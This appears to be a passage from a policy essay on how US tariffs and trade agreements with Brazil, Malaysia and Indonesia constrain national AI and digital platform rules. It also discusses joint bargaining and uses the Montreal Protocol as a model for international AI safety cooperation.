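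In July 2026 the United States imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain Brazilian goods, and USTR said that a year of intensive negotiation had not resolved the dispute. The tariff was a response to complaints about Brazil's platform rules as well as ethanol, deforestation, corruption, patents and payment systems, so it is impossible to tell how much of it is due to the platform rules. In November the US government proposed further tariffs on sugar and aircraft to "help bring Brazil to the table", according to Xinhua's *U.S. proposes new tariffs on Brazilian imports* (2026).

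Brazil has asked the World Trade Organization to rule on the tariffs. The United States blocked its first request for a panel of judges on 24 November, as the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports. Under WTO rules, the United States can't block a second request alone. But if Brazil won, the United States could appeal to a body that has no members, because it has blocked all appointments. At the November meeting, it rejected a request from 132 WTO members to fill the vacancies, the 102nd time the request had been made.

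### The clauses Malaysia and Indonesia accepted

Malaysia and Indonesia both wanted lower American tariffs. Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States in October 2025, and Indonesia signed a similar one in February 2026. The Malaysia–United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade forbids digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact". A digital services tax is a tax on the revenue of large online companies. A tax that applies to every company above a certain size treats companies alike in law, but it may still discriminate in fact if all the companies above that size are American.

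CCIA (2026), an association of technology companies, calls digital services taxes discriminatory. The taxes typically apply only to the largest companies, such as Meta, Alphabet and Amazon, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). Governments can reply that they chose the size thresholds to spare small firms. An AI safety rule for the largest developers would raise the same argument, because many of those developers are American.

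Malaysia also promised not to discriminate against American digital services, though a footnote preserves its right to regulate in the public interest. The Indonesia–United States agreement contains the same promise without the footnote. Neither clause forbids a rule that applies equally to everyone, so Malaysia could probably still require every popular chatbot to publish its error rates in Malay.

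Testing a model before release might be harder, because neither country may demand source code or other "proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business there. A regulator may still demand code or an algorithm for a specific investigation or inspection, such as one into a chatbot that has already harmed people. But a law that made every developer hand over its model for checks before launch might breach the agreement.

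Some clauses could protect people. Indonesia and Malaysia both agreed to ban imports made with forced labour and to cooperate in restricting dealings with companies on the US Entity List, such as Hikvision. Because of its forced-labour promise, Indonesia got a duty of 10 percent in July 2026 instead of 12.5 percent, according to the law firm DFDL's *US Indonesia Trade Deal*. Malaysia got the lower rate on similar terms, according to Yusof (2026) in *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived*. The United States can evidently use trade to raise standards for workers abroad. However, its manufacturers also benefit when foreign rivals stop using forced labour, and they would have no such benefit from better content moderation in Malay.

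Neither agreement is in force. The day after Indonesia signed, the US Supreme Court ruled that the president had no power to impose the tariffs that had pushed both countries to negotiate. Malaysia's trade minister declared its agreement "null and void" in March. The government withdrew the statement a day later but then reconfirmed it, according to CSIS's *The Latest on Southeast Asia*. Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States* reports that Malaysia never ratified the deal and that its previous trade minister had admitted it was lopsided. Indonesia hasn't ratified its agreement either.

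The deals still have some influence. In November 2026 Malaysia was negotiating to keep its total tariff at the agreed 19 percent (Winarno, 2026, *Malaysia teruskan rundingan, pertahan tarif AS tidak lebih 19 peratus*). Its trade minister argued that it should keep the benefit of signing early (Malaysiakini, 2026, *'You promised us 19pct'*). A government asking for a promised tariff has a reason to keep its own promises, even ones that don't yet bind it.

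A country that gives up a rule may get little in return. Both agreements let the United States impose further tariffs for reasons such as unfair trade or national security, and neither sets up a tribunal. In June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on any country that taxed American digital services, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals.

### Which countries gave way

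Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks. Americans for Tax Reform, a campaign group that opposes such taxes, says the decision reopened the talks. India ended its levy on foreign online advertising the same year. For both countries, the revenue from these taxes was small compared with their exports to the United States.

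Brazil has so far kept its platform rules and paid the tariff. Its government has also stood by a bill to regulate digital markets, according to *Tarifaço dos EUA pressiona PL das big techs* (2026) from Sputnik Brasil, a Russian state outlet relaying other media. The European Union has kept its rules too. In July 2026, American lawmakers urged Trump to investigate those rules as unfair trade, according to Stanciuc's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (2026). Three days later, Trump announced an investigation over the EU's fines on American companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*. The Commission was nonetheless planning to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI in December.

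These few cases suggest that governments give up taxes more readily than rules about speech and safety. But Brazil and the EU are large markets, so they might have resisted pressure over taxes too. The cases also leave out governments that never proposed a rule because they expected retaliation, and those may be the poorest countries.

### Bargaining as a bloc

Countries can increase their leverage by making the same demand together. Suppose a company earns $20 million a year in each of five countries, and a shared safeguard would cost it $50 million a year. If one country demanded the safeguard alone, the company would leave. If all five threatened to block the service together, it would comply, because it would otherwise lose $100 million a year. But if each country needed its own reviewers at $25 million a year, the total cost would be $125 million and the company would still leave.

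The European Commission enforces the AI Act for all 27 EU members and also negotiates their trade policy, so the United States can't offer Latvia a lower tariff for dropping the Act. Malaysia and Indonesia belong to a regional bloc, ASEAN, but each negotiated alone with Washington. Malaysia promised to consult the United States before making a digital trade agreement with another country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". The clause on trade in services exempts ASEAN agreements, but the digital trade clause doesn't, so it could complicate common digital rules in the region. The African Union adopted an AI strategy in 2024 but has no power to fine a company.

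Poorer countries' leverage may also shrink. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, expect advanced AI to reduce demand for the cheap labour these countries sell and make them more dependent on rich ones. A country that loses its call centres would have less income to spend on AI services and might be more afraid of losing its remaining exports. Abungu and colleagues therefore urge people who care about these countries to try to influence AI development now.

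### What made the Montreal Protocol work

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, nearly every state has given up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Countries have phased out about 99 percent of the substances the treaty controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

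Members of the Montreal Protocol stopped trading ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed outside, so refusing to join meant losing suppliers and customers. Developing countries got about ten extra years to phase out the chemicals, and richer members paid much of the cost of that switch through a common fund. Members could also catch cheating. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and other scientists traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese government tightened enforcement.

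The Montreal Protocol was not the only reason CFC emissions fell. The economists Murdoch and Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries, for their own reasons, had cut emissions by more than the treaty required before it took full effect. The United States expected the benefit of preventing skin cancers among Americans to far exceed the cost of the cuts. A few companies made most of the chemicals and were able to develop substitutes.

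A treaty to stop AI models from explaining, in any language, how to make poisons could rely on the same self-interest, since the victims might be anywhere, but a treaty on moderating Amharic content couldn't, because most of the harm stays in Ethiopia. The Amharic treaty could still include a similar fund, which might pay the fixed cost of building safety tests in languages that companies ignore, and independent testers could fill the role of the atmospheric scientists. The trade measure would be harder to copy. If members agreed to buy AI only from companies that passed those tests, the United States could treat the restriction as a burden on its commerce and respond with tariffs, as it did with Brazil.
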